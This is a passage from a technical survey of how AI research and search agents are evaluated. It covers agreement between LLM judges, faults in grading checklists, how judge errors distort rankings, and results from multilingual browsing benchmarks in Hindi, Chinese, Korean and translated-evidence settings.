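### Agreement between judges

Many tests have no human verdicts, so their makers compare two judges instead. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance. If two judges agree on a share $p_o$ of the items, and would agree on a share $p_e$ by chance given how often each says "yes", then

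$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Adjusting for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is rare. Wang and colleagues found that the two judges agreed on 99.0% of 25,164 verdicts on RubricAtlas's negative criteria, which are rarely triggered. Chance alone would have produced 98.4% agreement, so kappa was only 0.39.

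On RubricAtlas's ordinary yes-or-no checkpoints, the judges agreed 85.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports less agreement on ResearcherBench, a test with 65 questions about AI research and 931 checklist items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded reports from three deep research products and agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53.

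Agreement also depended on the kind of item. The ResearcherBench judges disagreed on 27.9% of the items that called for critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing things or going into detail. In RubricAtlas, the judges agreed little more than chance would predict when they looked for general flaws in an argument, with a median kappa of 0.16 across ten such rules. For the rule about qualifying sources, one judge flagged 341 questions and the other 25, with only 8 in common.

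Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. To check for this, the first author of *RubricAtlas*, a finance graduate student, marked 300 checkpoints without seeing the judges' verdicts. The author agreed with one judge on 74.3% of them (kappa 0.49) and with the other on 71.7% (0.43). These figures probably understate the judges' usual accuracy, because the sample included unusually many checkpoints on which the judges disagreed, and a human can agree with only one judge on each of those.

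### Marking independently or endorsing a verdict

In some studies, people see the judge's verdict before giving their own. For *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people review a judge's work on 254 criteria from ten reports. The reviewers received the reports along with the judge's scores and its analysis of each criterion.

A reviewer's agreement with the grader is weaker evidence when the reviewer has read the grader's explanation first than when the reviewer has marked the report independently. Reviewers tend to accept a plausible explanation they have just read, especially in borderline cases where another verdict would have seemed equally reasonable. False claims of omission are particularly hard to catch. If the explanation wrongly states that a report never mentions side effects, the reviewer has to search the whole report to find the mistake.

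Reviewers who check a judge's verdicts can endorse far more of them than are correct. If a judge gets 20 of 100 items wrong, and reviewers notice five of those mistakes while accepting every correct verdict, they endorse 95% of the verdicts although the judge is right only 80% of the time. Reviewers who marked the items before seeing the verdicts would not have this problem.

### Finer items or more specific ones?

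A broad criterion such as "quality of analysis" lets a judge decide what to look at. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites CheckEval, a 2025 method for grading text with checklists, among the attempts to make grading more consistent by splitting broad criteria into finer ones. The results in *DEER* suggest that splitting alone may not be enough.

In one study, two domain experts rated each of 45 research reports, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of five model judges. The judges first gave an overall rating. The researchers then added broad dimensions, then 101 finer items that each judge scored from 1 to 10, and finally expert-written guidance for each task.

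| What the judges received | Correlation with experts | Standard deviation across judges | Agreement among judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an overall rating | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Broad dimensions added | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 101 finer items added | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Expert guidance added | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

The last column is Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two judges and for numerical scores.

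Adding finer items lowered the judges' correlation with experts by 0.02, far less than the variation between judges, so the items probably made little difference. Expert guidance clearly improved the judges' agreement with experts, but it stayed below the correlation of 0.81 between the human experts.

DEER's 101 items are the same for every task, but its guidance is written for each task and lists statements a judge can check about what an adequate report should contain. The guidance is more like a ResearchRubrics checklist than the 101 items are. DEER's results support telling the judge what a good answer contains, but they don't show that asking smaller questions helps by itself.

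### Can a cheap judge do the job?

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered the questions and graded all the answers. Lin measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from the judges.

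The two cheapest judges had an intraclass correlation of 0.913, compared with 0.922 for all six. Two much more expensive judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 at high effort, had a lower correlation of 0.813. The choice among the six original judges explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores.

Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. Lin uses "rubric" to mean the grading criteria and the official answer, if there is one.

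| What the judges had | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well made the judges less consistent and raised scores by 7.4 points out of 100. More reasoning effort also began to help, presumably because the judges now had to work out the answers themselves.

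Exam answers are probably easier to grade than web research. Many exam questions have an official answer that won't change, and the answers in this experiment averaged only about 230 to 520 characters. A research report can run to thousands of words and spread the evidence for one checklist item over several sections, and it often has no official answer. List questions fall in between. A MARCA item that names the expected winner works much like an official answer, so an older judge such as GPT-4.1 may be adequate for grading it.

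Lin's AI judges were consistent, but no human graded the same answers. As a partial check, Lin had the judges grade the two easiest cases: blank answer sheets, which always scored zero, and the official answers, which averaged 99%.

Rao and Callison-Burch compared a cheap judge, Gemini 3 Flash, with human graders on answers to university chemistry questions. It agreed with the humans on 78.0% of 819 verdicts, and on 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. A small model trained for this task reached 86.8% in an earlier study. Cheap judges can therefore agree closely with each other and still differ from human graders on about a fifth of the items.

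A model can also be too weak to serve as a judge. On a set of 80 chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash had an average kappa of 0.68 against the reference labels, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored almost exactly zero. Having a model grade the same answer several times and vote can remove random errors, but not mistakes the model makes every time. Voting didn't reliably help, raising Gemini's accuracy by at most 1.1 points and lowering GPT-5.4-nano's.

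### Nine faults in checklists

An accurate judge is no help if the checklist is faulty. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) present RIFT, a scheme that lists nine faults a checklist can have. The table gives invented examples for reports on the Golden Globes.

| Fault | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bundled | "Names the best actor and the best director" | A report with only one of them has no clear verdict |
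| Rigid | "Says that the ceremony lasted 183 minutes" | "About three hours" fails |
| Subjective | "Gives a sufficient overview of the winners" | Judges differ on what is sufficient |
| Unverifiable | "Uses the best sources available" | The judge sees only the sources that the report cites |
| Redundant | Two items ask for the best actor in different words | One omission loses points twice |
| Missing | No item covers the television awards | A report can skip them for free |
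| Misaligned | "Names the designers of the winners' clothes" | The user didn't ask about clothes |
| Easy to game | "Cites at least ten sources" | Ten irrelevant links are enough |
| Badly weighted | Neat headings count for more than the winners | A tidy report with wrong names scores well |

A checklist item that bundles several facts is harsher than a separate item for each, as with WideSearch's row scores. If a report has an independent 80% chance of including each of two facts, it has a 64% chance of passing an item that requires both. This harshness is a fault when the facts are useful separately.

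A misaligned item can be hard to recognise because it is still about the subject. One item on DRBench Pro's checklist for early roguelike games is about fixed seeds, the starting values from which a program can generate large worlds. Huang and colleagues consider this technical extension useful for telling reports apart, but a good history of the genre doesn't need to cover it, just as it doesn't need to cover save scumming.

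Aich and colleagues also looked for bad weighting in 48 expert-written rubrics from two tests of professional and computer tasks. In 10 of them, the criteria with the highest weights tended to be the less essential ones. GPT-5.5 simulated the experts who judged what was essential, so this result suggests but doesn't prove that the rubrics' human authors were wrong.

Asking a model to check a checklist is an unreliable way to find such faults. Aich and colleagues damaged 60 sound rubrics in eight ways, then showed Claude Opus 4.8 the damaged and undamaged versions and asked it to name the fault in each or say that there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time, recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, and missed all 60 cases of unverifiable items. A simple statistical model that used 17 measurements of each rubric identified the fault in 75.0% of the damaged versions. However,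 it relied on how the measurements had changed from the undamaged version, which wouldn't exist for a new checklist.

### Adding examples and rewriting items

Small changes in wording can also affect the judge. Sharma and colleagues compared ResearchRubrics items with and without short examples of what would count, such as a particular study or policy. The examples raised macro-F1 by 1.2 to 2.8 points when there were two possible verdicts and by 2.5 to 3.6 points when there were three.

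A language model then rewrote the items with more qualifications and examples, and macro-F1 fell by 15 to 22 points. The longer items may have confused the judge, or the rewriting may have changed what they required. If an item requires a report to mention side effects and the rewritten version requires "common and serious side effects, with their frequency", a judge can apply the new wording perfectly and still disagree with experts who graded with the original.

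Models can still write usable items. Claude wrote all the items in DRBench Pro, where judges agreed with humans much more often. It based each item on a specific Wikipedia passage, with instructions not to go beyond it. In the ResearchRubrics experiment, a model was asked to elaborate on finished items, which makes it easy to add unintended requirements.

### Outdated answers and missing ones

A checklist item can be clear and relevant but out of date, a problem that MARCA's dynamic checklists address. If a fixed checklist names 14 ministers and one has since been replaced, an agent that finds all the current ministers scores 13/14, or 93%, while an agent that recites last year's list from memory scores 100%. The outdated answer ranks higher, and neither a better judge nor more runs would correct this.

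DRBench Pro requires its judge to rely only on the checklist item and the report, and to give zero to a report that contradicts the item. This keeps errors in the judge's own knowledge out of the scores, but a judge that follows these instructions may have to give zero to a correct report when the checklist is out of date.

Correct answers can also be missing from the list, and the effect depends on the scoring method. Suppose ten items are correct but the list has only eight. An agent that finds all ten gets a precision of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.89, while one that finds only the eight on the list gets an F1 of 1. DeepSearchQA would classify the more complete answer as hedging. Under checklist accuracy, both agents score 100%, so the two extra items neither lower nor raise the score.

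Testers can look for these faults by checking by hand the "wrong" answers that several good agents give independently. If four agents all name a ninth item, the list may be incomplete, or the agents may have copied the same mistaken web page, so the tester has to check the sources.

### How judge errors change a comparison

The effect of a judge's mistakes on a score is easy to calculate. Suppose an answer truly meets a share $s$ of the items. The judge passes a share $a$ of the items that the answer meets and wrongly passes a share $b$ of those that it doesn't. On average, the reported score is

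$$s' = as + b(1-s) = b + (a-b)s$$

If the judge has the same error rates for two systems, the measured gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by $a-b$, where $a$ is the share of satisfied checklist items that the judge marks as satisfied and $b$ is the share of unsatisfied items that it marks as satisfied. With $a = 0.75$ and $b = 0.25$, which is consistent with a macro-F1 of about 0.74, the measured gap is half the true gap.

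The ranking of two systems can reverse if the judge grades them differently. For example, system A might truly meet 62% of the items and system B 58%. In the last column, the judge passes 80% of the items that B meets, perhaps because B puts its findings under clear headings.

| System | True score | Same error rates | More generous to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62.0 | 56.0 | 56.0 |
| B | 58.0 | 54.0 | 56.9 |

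A difference of five points in one error rate is enough to turn a 4-point lead into a deficit of about 1 point.

Random errors can also reverse the order when the error rate is the same for both systems. With 728 equally weighted items (52 questions of 14 items each) and independent errors, B would come out ahead about 19% of the time. With 2,593 items, as in ResearchRubrics, this would happen about 5% of the time. A longer checklist reduces the effect of random errors, but not a judge's bias toward one system's style.

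The ResearcherBench results from Rao and Callison-Burch show that judges can differ in this way:

| Product | Score from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Score from Gemini 3 Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 69.2 | 81.0 | 11.8 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 62.0 | 77.1 | 15.1 |
| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 57.9 | 61.8 | 3.9 |

Gemini 3 Flash gave all three products higher scores than Claude did, but the difference was much smaller for Grok. Both judges ranked the products in the same order. With Claude as the judge, Gemini's lead of 7.2 points over OpenAI was statistically significant ($p = 0.003$). With Gemini 3 Flash, the lead was 3.9 points and could easily have been due to chance ($p = 0.219$). In ResearcherBench's original results, which used an older Claude model as the judge, OpenAI led by one point.

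Rankings were more stable in RubricAtlas. The GPT judge reversed only one of the 36 pairs of models that the DeepSeek judge placed more than one point apart, and none of the 28 pairs more than two points apart. The models' shared search tools may have helped by making the reports more alike in style, so that a strict judge was about equally strict with all of them.

A tester who knows the error rates can undo their average effect by solving the formula for the true score:

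$$s = \frac{s' - b}{a - b}$$

For system A, this gives $(0.56 - 0.25)/0.50 = 0.62$. For system B, the tester has to use the judge's higher pass rate of 0.80. Because the judge's rates can differ between systems, they must be estimated from human verdicts on each system separately. For each system, estimating a pass rate of about 75% to within 5 points takes roughly 290 items that humans have marked as met. This corrects the judge's mistakes but not flaws in the checklist, since the human verdicts are based on the same checklist.

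## Questions asked in other languages: news, Chinese and Korean

MARCA's Portuguese questions are translations of the English ones, so they cover the same facts. But people who search in Hindi or Korean often want facts that only local sources report. Three tests from 2025 and 2026 cover such facts. None of them uses item-by-item marking. One has five options per question, and the other two require a single short answer.

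### Same-day news in six languages

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with web search on 150 new questions a day from February 9 to 22, 2026. The questions came from that day's reporting by six BBC services, 25 from each, for a total of 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers. Each service has its own journalists and doesn't simply translate an English feed, so the questions differ between languages.

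Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one of the six models tested, wrote the questions. Each asks for one detail from an article, and the wrong options are close to the right one. For example, a Hindi question asks what percentage of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC article gives 7%, and the other options are 5%, 10%, 12% and 15%.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | English | French | Arabic | Hindi | Russian | Turkish |
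|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 96.3 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 | 98.0 | 95.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 97.4 | 95.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 90.6 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 75.4 | 86.9 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 54.6 | 68.3 | 74.3 |
| Average | 91.3 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 79.3 | 89.9 | 90.0 |

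Every model did worst in Hindi, while scores in the other four languages were within about 2 points of those in English on average. All six models answered the same 350 Hindi questions, though, so a harder set would have lowered all their scores. BBC Hindi carries more local, transport and education news, which the models found difficult in every language. Comparing questions on the same topic narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

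Turning off web search cut accuracy on the English questions by 31 to 46 points, to between 51% and 61%. Accuracy without search was also near 60% in Hindi, but search added less there, only 15 points for GPT-5. The Hindi questions were therefore not unusually hard to guess, which suggests that the models scored lower in Hindi because they had more trouble finding the answers online.

The answer options raise all these scores. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked the questions both with and without options. Without them, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70%, although the models' ranking stayed the same. GPT-5's accuracy in Arabic fell by 32 percentage points, or eight of 25 questions.

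### Finding the wrong page

Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause, with the majority deciding. All three agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so the share attributed to each cause is approximate.

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found no relevant page, or not enough information | 38.8% |
| Used a page on the same subject with different details | 32.7% |
| Found the right information but gave a malformed answer | 9.2% |
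| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, organization or place | 4.5% |
| Misread the right page | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or dropped a qualifier | 3.3% |

Suzgun and colleagues class the first two causes, which together account for 71.5% of the errors, as retrieval problems. Misreading the right page was rare. By contrast, GPT-5 usually failed on WebDetective after finding enough evidence, but those questions require an agent to connect several pages, whereas a news question usually needs only one.

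Some of the errors in the second row may come from disagreements between sources. On the question about sailors, GPT-5 answered 10% and cited a website other than the BBC. The question doesn't mention the BBC, so a user would have no reason to prefer the BBC's figure. An English question was about how many people watched Bad Bunny's Super Bowl half-time show. The BBC's figure was 125 million, but Gemini 3 Pro chose 135 million. It had also found a Nielsen figure of 128.2 million, which wasn't among the options.

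The models cited English Wikipedia more than any other site, even for Hindi questions, where it received 3.1% of citations. The Hindustan Times followed with 2.5%, Aaj Tak with 2.2% and India Today with 2.1%. Of these, only Aaj Tak publishes mainly in Hindi. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that the models use English pages that cover the same subject but give different figures.

That may explain some of the errors, but the citation counts are weak evidence that it explains the Hindi gap, because the four sites together received under 10% of the citations. The models also relied on English sites for Russian questions. English Wikipedia and the Guardian together received 5.4% of those citations, compared with 2.2% for the most-cited Russian outlet, yet accuracy in Russian was almost as high as in English. The researchers sent every query from servers in the US, which may have brought up more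 English pages than a user in India would see.

Access to the BBC may affect the comparison between models too. Grok 4 attributed 28.5% of its answers to BBC articles, while GPT-5 almost never cited the BBC and Claude never did. The BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site, so those that comply have to find the same facts elsewhere. Claude still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, so other sites must have reported most of the facts.

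### Questions with a false premise

In a separate experiment, Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in each of 100 English-language questions. One question states that Jesse Jackson Jr. has died at 84 and asks for his birth name. The person who died was his father, the civil rights leader, so the correct option is "None of the above", but GPT-5 chose "Jesse Louis Jackson".

| Model | Noticed the false premise | Chose the correct option |
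|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

These models scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions from the same days. With six options, random guessing would be right 17% of the time, so GPT-5 did barely better than chance.

Noticing a false premise and choosing the right option are partly separate skills. Claude noticed the false premise but chose a wrong option at least 32 times, and Grok chose the right option without pointing out the false premise at least 11 times. In a real conversation, Claude's behavior could be more useful than its score suggests, because a user who learns that the premise is false can ask again. The results don't show how often models accept the mistakes that users ordinarily make, or whether they do so more often in other languages.

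### BrowseComp-ZH: puzzles for the Chinese web

*BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) applied BrowseComp's method to Chinese. Ten annotators with master's degrees or doctorates chose short facts and worked backwards from them to write the questions. The answer to one question is the television drama *Love of Parents*, and the question gives only clues about its cast. The second female lead entered show business in 1993, the female lead's husband comes from the city of Huzhou, and the male lead appeared on the Spring Festival Gala, China's main New Year broadcast, six years later.

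The writers tried three sets of keywords on each of Baidu, Bing and Google, and revised a question if the answer appeared on the first page of results. This produced 480 questions. Other annotators then had ten minutes per question, without AI, and the team dropped the 76 they solved. Several AI systems then answered the remaining 404, and annotators checked whether any alternative answers fitted the clues. The team dropped another 115 questions at this stage, leaving 289.

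More than a quarter of the difficult questions had a second valid answer. The check could find only alternatives that one of the AI systems proposed, so a few ambiguous questions may remain. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee every question has only one answer.

In 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research scored highest, with 42.9%. The next best result was 29.1%, from OpenAI's o1, which had no web access. Deep Research, Doubao's deep search and Perplexity all searched in several rounds and scored between 22.6% and 42.9%. Three products that searched once scored between 7.6% and 12.2%. The products also used different models, which could also explain the gap. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 23.2% without search to 7.6% with it, much as it did on SealQA.

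Those scores are now out of date. *SearchArt* (July 2026), a paper on training search agents, lists results for newer models from OpenAI and Google, and *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (July 2026) gives results for two smaller models. The table compares the models' scores, in percent, on BrowseComp-ZH and the original English test.

| Model | BrowseComp (English) | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.9 | 63 |
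| GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.7 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9 | 74.8 |
| Apodex-1.0-mini | 71.5 | 80.6 |
| Qwen-UI-Agent, 27B | 64.1 | 75.0 |

GPT-5.2 scored 10 points higher on the Chinese test than on the English one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11 points lower. The tests use different questions, so neither result shows which language the model handles better. Comparing how the models rank on each test is more informative. GPT-5.4 was far ahead of GPT-5.2 in English but level with it in Chinese, so its lead on the English test didn't carry over to the Chinese one. However, the scores may come from different search tools and settings.

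The Chinese scores of the five newest models are also too close to rank with confidence. With 289 questions, a score of about 75% has a margin of error of 5 points either way. The questions have been public since 2025, so some agents may have come across the answers.

### K-BrowseComp: puzzles for the Korean web

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) published 300 questions in *K-BrowseComp*, which people wrote and native Korean speakers validated. The writers weren't allowed to use AI to create them. Every question needs at least four steps or four conditions, and public web pages must contain the evidence as text. One question starts from question 29 in the Korean section of a mock university entrance exam from June 2018. The agent has to identify the poem discussed in that question, its poet, the poet's tenth collection, and the title of the thirteenth poem in that collection.

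The writers also listed the key facts needed to reach each answer. Reviewers used this checklist to validate the questions, but the published scores are based only on the final answer.

Each model could make up to ten searches per question. The table shows accuracy and the average number of searches for right and wrong answers.

| Model | Correct answers | Searches when right | Searches when wrong |
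|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.7% | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.7% | 8.2 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.0% | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.3% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| K-EXAONE (LG) | 10.3% | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| A.X-4.0 (SK Telecom) | 5.3% | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| HyperCLOVA X SEED Think (Naver) | 2.3% | 6.7 | 6.8 |

The three Korean companies' models came last, so being built for Korean didn't make up for weak search skills. A.X-4.0 usually stopped after one or two searches. K-EXAONE often found a relevant page and then lost track of the person or thing it was looking for. A fourth Korean model, Kakao's Kanana, produced so many malformed tool calls that it received no score.

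Lee and colleagues contrast GPT-5.5's 45.7% on the Korean questions with its 84.4% on the English BrowseComp, and DeepSeek's 30.0% with its 83.4%. These drops can't be attributed to the Korean web alone, because the questions also differ and ten searches may be too few for puzzles of this kind. When DeepSeek was wrong, it had almost always used up its searches.

To test the search limit, the team gave two of the weaker models 20 searches per question on a sample of 100 questions. K-EXAONE's score rose from 12% to 16%, and Gemma's slipped from 29% to 28%. This suggests that extra searches do little for weaker models, but GPT-5.5 might make better use of them. Switching the search engine from Perplexity to Exa had a larger effect on Gemma, whose score fell to 17%, while K-EXAONE's rose to 15%.

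Many failures came after the model had found useful pages. In one case, the model had to name a K-pop group from clues about a competition before its debut, a member's nationality, and its albums. It searched for each clue separately but never checked all the clues against the same list of groups. It answered "Winner", which didn't fit the clue about albums. The correct answer was "Ladies' Code". In other runs, the model settled on the first plausible candidate and then searched only for support. Lee and colleagues give examples of these failures but don't count them. Both also occur in English tests.

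Four native speakers also tried 30 of the questions, with a search engine and half an hour per question. They solved one, while GPT-5.5 had solved 15 of the same 30. A low score on K-BrowseComp therefore doesn't mean an agent searches the Korean web worse than a Korean user.

The team also had Claude Opus 4.7 write 100 more questions aimed at known weaknesses of AI models, and kept only those that two smaller models failed. GPT-5.5 scored 26% on this set. People solved eight of a sample of 30, a higher rate than on the human-written questions, so difficulty for a model is a poor guide to difficulty for a person. Both sets ask for single answers, whereas *Ko-WideSearch* uses similar methods to build Korean questions that ask for complete lists.

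### Translated and locally written questions

Translating a question keeps the task the same, but the best evidence may still be in English. An agent that searches in English, as some may do on MARCA, could score well without reading any Portuguese pages. Its score would not show that it can help someone who needs information from a Brazilian town council.

Locally written questions test local sources, but they also change the difficulty. BBC Hindi's questions differ from BBC Russian's in subject, prominence and the number of other outlets that covered the story. BrowseComp-ZH and K-BrowseComp also each have their own writers, checks and search limits. A lower score can reflect poor understanding of the language, pages missing from the search engine or harder questions.

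Zhou and colleagues argue against translating English browsing questions into Chinese. Translated clues can sound unnatural and match nothing, or they can turn into keywords that lead straight to the answer. Sites such as Wikipedia and IMDb, which English puzzles often rely on, may have no close Chinese equivalent. These problems are serious for puzzles, whose difficulty depends on exact wording, but matter less for a question that directly asks for all the winners of an award.

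Translating the local questions into English would separate some of these causes. Suppose an agent answers 45% of the K-BrowseComp questions correctly in Korean and 60% in English. The facts and the Korean web are the same both times, so the 15-point difference must come from the language of the question or from the translation. If both scores are 45%, the difficulty probably lies in the Korean sources or in the puzzles themselves. Keeping the question in English and changing the language of the evidence requires a frozen corpus.

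### Separating translation errors from model errors

Bad translations are a problem for any comparison based on translation. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, measured how much of the gap between languages they cause. Agents in their test carry out tasks in a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar, so "search" means finding information in those apps, not on the web. The Meta team machine-translated the tasks, the contents of the apps and the expected answers into ten languages.

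An agent passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts. All seven agents did worse outside English, by 8.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 18.4 for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. To find the causes, the team studied tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 passed in English but failed in another language. A language model compared each failed attempt with a successful English one, read the translated materials and the judge's reasons, and attributed the failure to the agent, the translation or the grading.

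| Claude's record on the task in the other language | Agent | Translation | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never succeeded | 33% | 59% | 8% |
| Succeeded in some attempts | 75% | 12% | 13% |
| Both groups, weighted | 55.4% | 34.5% | 10.1% |

The first two rows differ because a serious translation error makes every attempt fail. If the translated task mentions a contact who isn't in the translated address book, no agent can complete it. A model's own mistakes are less consistent, so it may succeed on the next try.

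The published shares imply how much each group contributes. If $w$ is the weight of the tasks that Claude never completed, then

$$0.59\,w + 0.12\,(1-w) = 0.345$$

which gives a $w$ of about 0.48. If the team had studied only those tasks, it would have blamed translation for most of the gap. With both groups included, the agent accounts for 55%. On single attempts, Claude's gap was 14.0 points, so roughly 8 points would come from the agent, 5 from translation and 1 from grading. These shares apply only to Claude, and a weaker agent could have a different mix.

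Caciolai and colleagues also estimate that translation errors made only 6.4% of translated tasks impossible for Claude. That figure excludes translations that made a task harder but still possible, which also occurred, as the second row of the table shows.

Translation errors are sometimes hard to tell apart from agent errors. English marks whether a noun is singular or plural, while Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian often leave this to context, so a translated request to delete "the message" could also mean several messages. The team's linguists found that agents sometimes did too much when the translation lacked such cues, and classed this as the agent's failure. A more careful translator could have prevented some of these mistakes by stating the number.

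Five people reviewed 140 of the automatic labels and agreed with 91.4%, but they saw each label before deciding, so the figure is probably too high.

A tester could use the same method on MARCA by comparing failed Portuguese runs with successful English ones. A fourth cause of failure is possible on the web, because the page that answered the English question may have no Portuguese counterpart. This problem did not arise in the simulated phone, where the team translated everything the agent could read.

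## Cross-lingual BrowseComp-Plus: English questions, evidence in twelve languages

BrowseComp-ZH and K-BrowseComp change the language of both the questions and the evidence, so either could cause a low score. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, June 2026) introduces Cross-lingual BrowseComp-Plus (XBCP), which keeps the English questions and answers of BrowseComp-Plus and translates only the documents that support the answers.

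### The evidence list as a checklist

BrowseComp supplies only questions and answers, so Chen and colleagues had to find the supporting pages for BrowseComp-Plus. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked which web page supported each clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the pages, marking the passage that justified each clue and deciding whether the pages together were enough to answer the question. BrowseComp-Plus contains the 830 questions that passed. The checks also exposed mistakes in BrowseComp. One question was about an author who later returned to acting, but the author and the actor were two people with the same name.

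One of the 830 questions asks for the title of a research publication on cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread*, and three documents support it:

| Clue | Supporting document |
|---|---|
| Published before June 2023, on these subjects | The paper, dated May 17, 2023 |
| One of three authors was an assistant professor in West Bengal | A staff page at the Haldia Institute of Technology |
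| Another author has a PhD | A profile listing a doctorate from University College Dublin |

This list is the checklist, and evidence recall is the share of its documents that the agent's searches returned. An agent that finds the paper and the staff page but not the profile has an evidence recall of 2/3, whatever it answers. It may still answer correctly, because the title is on the paper. Questions have an average of 6.1 supporting documents, of which 2.9 contain the answer.

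Evidence recall can overstate what the agent read. In Chen and colleagues' standard setup, each search shows the first 512 tokens of five documents, and a document counts as found even if the useful passage comes later. Evidence recall can also understate what the agent knows. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 57 of the questions with a collection of 553 million web pages. It answered 68.4% correctly with an evidence recall of only 20.4%, because many pages outside the evidence list gave the same facts.

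The rest of the corpus consists of distractors. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, and Chen and colleagues added the pages Google returned for them. These distractors no longer hinder the best systems much. In November 2026, Vuong and colleagues reported 94.9% accuracy and 94.5% evidence recall for GPT-5.4 on the standard English corpus. The agents in XBCP are weaker, so its results don't show how much translation would affect the strongest current models.

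### Translating the documents

GPT-5.4 translated the supporting documents into eleven languages. Seven have plenty of text online: Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. The other four, Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, have much less. English is the twelfth language, and its documents were not translated.

Lu and colleagues arranged the documents in two ways. In the arrangement they call cross-lingual, all the evidence for a question is in the same language, and each language has 69 or 70 questions. In the arrangement they call multilingual, they distributed the 5,040 supporting documents at random, 420 to each language, so the evidence for one question can be in several languages.

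The distractors stayed in English, so a translated page competes with English pages that are easier to match to an English query. This is realistic for someone searching a mostly English web, but it makes the evidence harder to find than if everything were in one language. It also makes a page's language a clue, because a page in Zulu is almost certain to be evidence for some question.

Bilingual experts compared 200 translations in each of the 11 languages with the originals and rated each translation from 1 to 5 for accuracy, fluency and completeness. Every average was above 4. Accuracy was highest for Portuguese (4.89) and lowest for Zulu (4.10). A 4 means a few minor errors that don't affect overall comprehension.

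### Agents and retrievers

The retriever is the part of the search tool that ranks documents for a query. Keyword retrieval, here BM25, ranks documents by how many of the query's words they contain, giving more weight to rare words. Embedding retrieval uses a model to turn the query and each document into a list of numbers, and returns the documents whose lists are most similar to the query's. An embedding model trained on several languages can match "bread" to the French "pain", which BM25 can't do.

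Lu and colleagues tested BM25 and four embedding models, of which Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-8B was generally the best. The main agents were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B, and OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.4 judged the answers and accepted a correct name in another language.

### What the agents lost

The table gives accuracy and evidence recall in percent. Except in the second row, the retriever is Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

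| Agent | Accuracy, original | Mixed | One language | Recall, original | Mixed | One language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.70 | 48.80 | 42.29 | 72.77 | 59.78 | 53.82 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, BM25 | 45.06 | 18.55 | 17.47 | 51.08 | 18.15 | 18.51 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 38.55 | 18.19 | 17.95 | 43.14 | 28.08 | 26.74 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.07 | 14.58 | 15.18 | 48.19 | 29.85 | 28.85 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.89 | 12.05 | 11.93 | 42.91 | 24.60 | 23.95 |

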